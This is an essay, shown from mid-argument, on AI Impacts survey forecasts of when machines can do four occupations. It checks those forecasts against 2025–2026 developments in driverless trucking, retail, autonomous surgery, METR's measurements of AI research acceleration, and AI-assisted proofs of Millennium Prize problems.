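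His most debatable step was to combine the answers about HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, weighting the two questions equally. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, and for 2048 the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

Adamczewski argues that the two questions are versions of the same question, and that readers will remember a single headline number whatever the researchers do. If the papers offer two, he says, people can choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint and found that six reported only the HLMI forecast, one reported both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest reported neither. He also notes that the original researchers combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, despite the large difference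 between them.

A good reply to that last point is that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions ask about exactly the same event, while it is only arguable that the questions about tasks and occupations do. If people who answered about jobs were allowing for obstacles unrelated to what machines can do, the combined date of 2073 is not an answer to either question. Adamczewski acknowledges a related objection, that expert opinion may be too unstable across framings for any single figure to represent it, but he thinks some aggregation is necessary to get useful results. He is moderately confident that combining the two is an improvement.

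Combining the two broad questions doesn't help date the automation of AI researchers, because the surveys never asked the HLMI group about specific occupations. That group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047. To be consistent, its members would have had to expect AI researchers to be automatable by then too, at least six years earlier than the respondents who were asked about that occupation expected.

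## What has happened since in trucking, shops, surgery and AI research

AI Impacts never set a test for when an occupation has become fully automatable, so someone has to judge whether unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, even where no employer has tried it. A 50% date is also hard to refute with one early or late outcome, because even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about half of all events happen before their 50% dates and half after. None of the 50% dates has arrived yet. The earliest is 2027, for truck drivers in the 2016 wave.

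The ten-year answers from 2016 are easier to check because the ten years ended in mid-2026. The median chances were 50% for truck driver, 30% for retail salesperson, 5% for surgeon and 0% for AI researcher. Someone who gave all four answers would have expected 0.85 of the four occupations, on average, to be automatable by now. If the four were independent, the chance of none being automatable was about one in three. None seems to have met the standard by mid-2026, which is reasonably consistent with these answers. But answering 0% for every occupation would have been more accurate, so four occupations over ten years are too little evidence to distinguish good forecasting from consistent skepticism.

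### Driverless freight

Aurora Innovation, a US developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. It started with daytime runs in good weather and added night driving that summer. Within weeks of the launch, the truck manufacturer PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed, though it said this observer would not drive. Kodiak Robotics was already delivering sand by driverless truck on off-road routes in the oilfields of West Texas.

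These services handle the easiest part of the job to automate, the long drive between two depots on a familiar route. Truck drivers also back into cramped loading docks, secure loads, deal with breakdowns and drive through cities in snow. The survey asked about truck drivers in general, so highway freight in Texas is only part of the work respondents had to consider.

It is harder to tell whether the trucks are cheaper. Drivers' pay is one of the largest costs in US trucking, and federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel per shift, so a truck that needs no driver could save a lot of money. An observer in the cab removes most of that saving. Aurora was also losing money heavily in 2025, but its losses are a poor guide to the cost per mile because most of its spending went on development. The service may well have grown since then, but a machine that can do the whole occupation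 would need to do far more than these companies were offering in 2025.

### Selling in shops and online

The best-known attempts to automate shops have mostly replaced cashiers. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to track what customers take, so they can leave without stopping to pay. In 2024 Amazon replaced it in its US Fresh supermarkets with shopping carts that scan the goods. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that people in India checked a large share of the transactions, which Amazon disputed. If the report was right, the system was not "unaided" in the survey's sense.

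A retail salesperson, unlike a cashier, finds out what a customer wants, explains the differences between products and persuades the customer to buy. Language models can do much of this in text. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting US users of ChatGPT buy goods from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. For products that customers don't need to handle, a chatbot may already give better advice than a typical salesperson, and it costs less per conversation.

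In a shop, the same person also fetches shoes from the stockroom, helps with fittings and tidies the shelves. In a separate task question about this sort of work, Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. Whether retail sales is close to automatable depends on whether the physical work is part of the occupation or only part of how shops now organize it, and respondents had to decide that for themselves. Machines may be close if online selling counts as the same job, but they are probably still some way off if they have to staff a shoe shop.

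### Surgery

Experiments with autonomous surgery have used animals and animal tissue. In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (Saeidi et al., 2022), a robot sewed together the cut ends of the bowel in four live pigs, under human supervision. *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025) tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal, in which it had to find, clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without a person taking over, but more slowly than a surgeon would have.

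Eight successes in eight operations are weak evidence that the robot is reliable. A robot with a true failure rate of 31% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all eight without a failure. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and showing with similar confidence that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. The test also used organs outside the body, which don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

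Surgeons also decide whether to operate, and they deal with complications afterward. AI systems may help with these decisions well before a robot can operate alone, but an occupation is fully automatable only when machines can do all of it. On the evidence up to 2025, surgery was much further from full automation than trucking.

### AI research

The most detailed recent evidence is about AI research, the occupation that respondents expected to be automated last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*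 (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's original data showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

A long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher for that many hours. The model still fails half of the tasks of that length, and much of a researcher's work has no answer to check against. METR also tested models on some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America, it asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so this is fairly strong evidence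 that public models can't yet do the whole job, though unreleased models may do better.

METR also studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

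If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through greater computing power and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and only the algorithmic half has sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

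Finding better algorithms also takes two inputs, researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so raising output by a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the simple model, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

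AI could make researchers ten times as fast and still be unable to do their job alone. This would happen if AI did nine tenths of the work almost instantly and researchers did the rest at their usual pace. The company would still need people for the last tenth, and under the survey's definition, the occupation is automatable only if machines can do that part too. It may be mostly the judgment that METR's evaluation found lacking, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

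Benchmarks may also be a poor reflection of everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task. But a gap this large suggests that a time horizon in hours is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's working day a model could take over. It doesn't conflict with METR's finding that progress has sped up.

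### A check from the mathematics questions

Events have largely answered one of the survey's mathematics questions, which makes it a useful check on the same group of experts. The 2023 survey asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, by about 2050.

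The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, is about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organizations that support Lean endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

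The achievement is enormous, but it does not meet the survey's condition, because an expert provided the early direction and the question excluded that kind of help. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and writes that "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

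OpenAI's solution of another Millennium Prize problem, ten weeks earlier, comes much closer. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down even when a flow starts out smooth. OpenAI published a proof that they can, with a version in Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, a task that closely resembles the survey's wording. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started.

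Whether this met the condition depends on how much OpenAI's staff steered the agents during those 88 hours. The company credits the proof to its system. OpenAI increased the number of agents from about 100 to as many as 10,000, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), but adding computing power doesn't give the agents mathematical guidance.

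There is also a dispute over training data. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Training on the pair's work wouldn't necessarily break the survey's condition, since all such models learn from human mathematics. But if the training data did include their drafts, the result would be weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

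On the most natural reading, AI did the task in just under three years, while respondents had forecast a 50% chance within 27 years. If the chance were the same every year, that forecast would imply about a 7% chance within three years. The early success was therefore a considerable surprise given their forecast, though they had not ruled it out.

People who had much more recent evidence were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035, and as recently as July 2026 they expected it in the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because many users don't revise theirs often. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

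Of the four occupations, the underestimate of progress in mathematics is most relevant to the forecast for AI researchers. A computer can check mathematical proofs and much of the code in AI research, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. A group that badly underestimated progress in one checkable field may well have underestimated it in another. The error is much less relevant to choosing a research direction, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. It is even less relevant to surgery and trucking, where practice is slow and a failed attempt can kill someone.

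This result should be read cautiously for two other reasons. The mathematics task was one of 39, and it attracts attention because its forecast was so wrong. A fair assessment would score all 39, including any that AI is achieving later than forecast. The task questions also set no condition on cost, unlike the occupation questions. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes work, more than the $1 million prize. It is hard to say what the same work would have cost with humans, because mathematicians had failed to solve the problem for about 90 years.

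### Whether the order still looks right

Respondents expected surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers, but the opposite order now looks more likely. If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI already does a large part of AI research at one leading company, while the most advanced autonomous surgery by 2025 was a set of operations on eight pig gallbladders. A new surgical robot also needs years of patient trials to show that it is better than a surgeon, whereas a company can test a new research agent in an afternoon.

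Perhaps respondents ranked the occupations by how hard they are for people. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Similar reasoning would put research after surgery. The ranking could still prove correct if the last part of a researcher's job is hard to automate, and faster AI research could lead to better surgical robots.

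Some recent forecasts put the automation of AI researchers very early. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. This definition is close to the survey's but stricter in one way, because it compares machines with the best people in the field. Yet their date is at least 26 years earlier than the 2023 survey's. If they are right, AI researcher could be the first of the four occupations to become automatable.

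Their forecast deserves some caution. In August 2026 the team's most bullish member had put the 50% point shortly before 2029. The team moved its dates earlier largely because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and most of the key evidence for that assessment is secret.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence made before 2026 gave later dates. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, and that the forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043 in 2023. All three dates are earlier than the survey's date for the job of AI researcher, which was after 2053. The comparison is loose, because a general AI system would not necessarily do a researcher's whole job better and more cheaply than a person.

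It would help to know what the survey's population of AI researchers thinks now, but even the 2024 wave took place before the events of 2025 and 2026, and its results had not been released as of October 2025.
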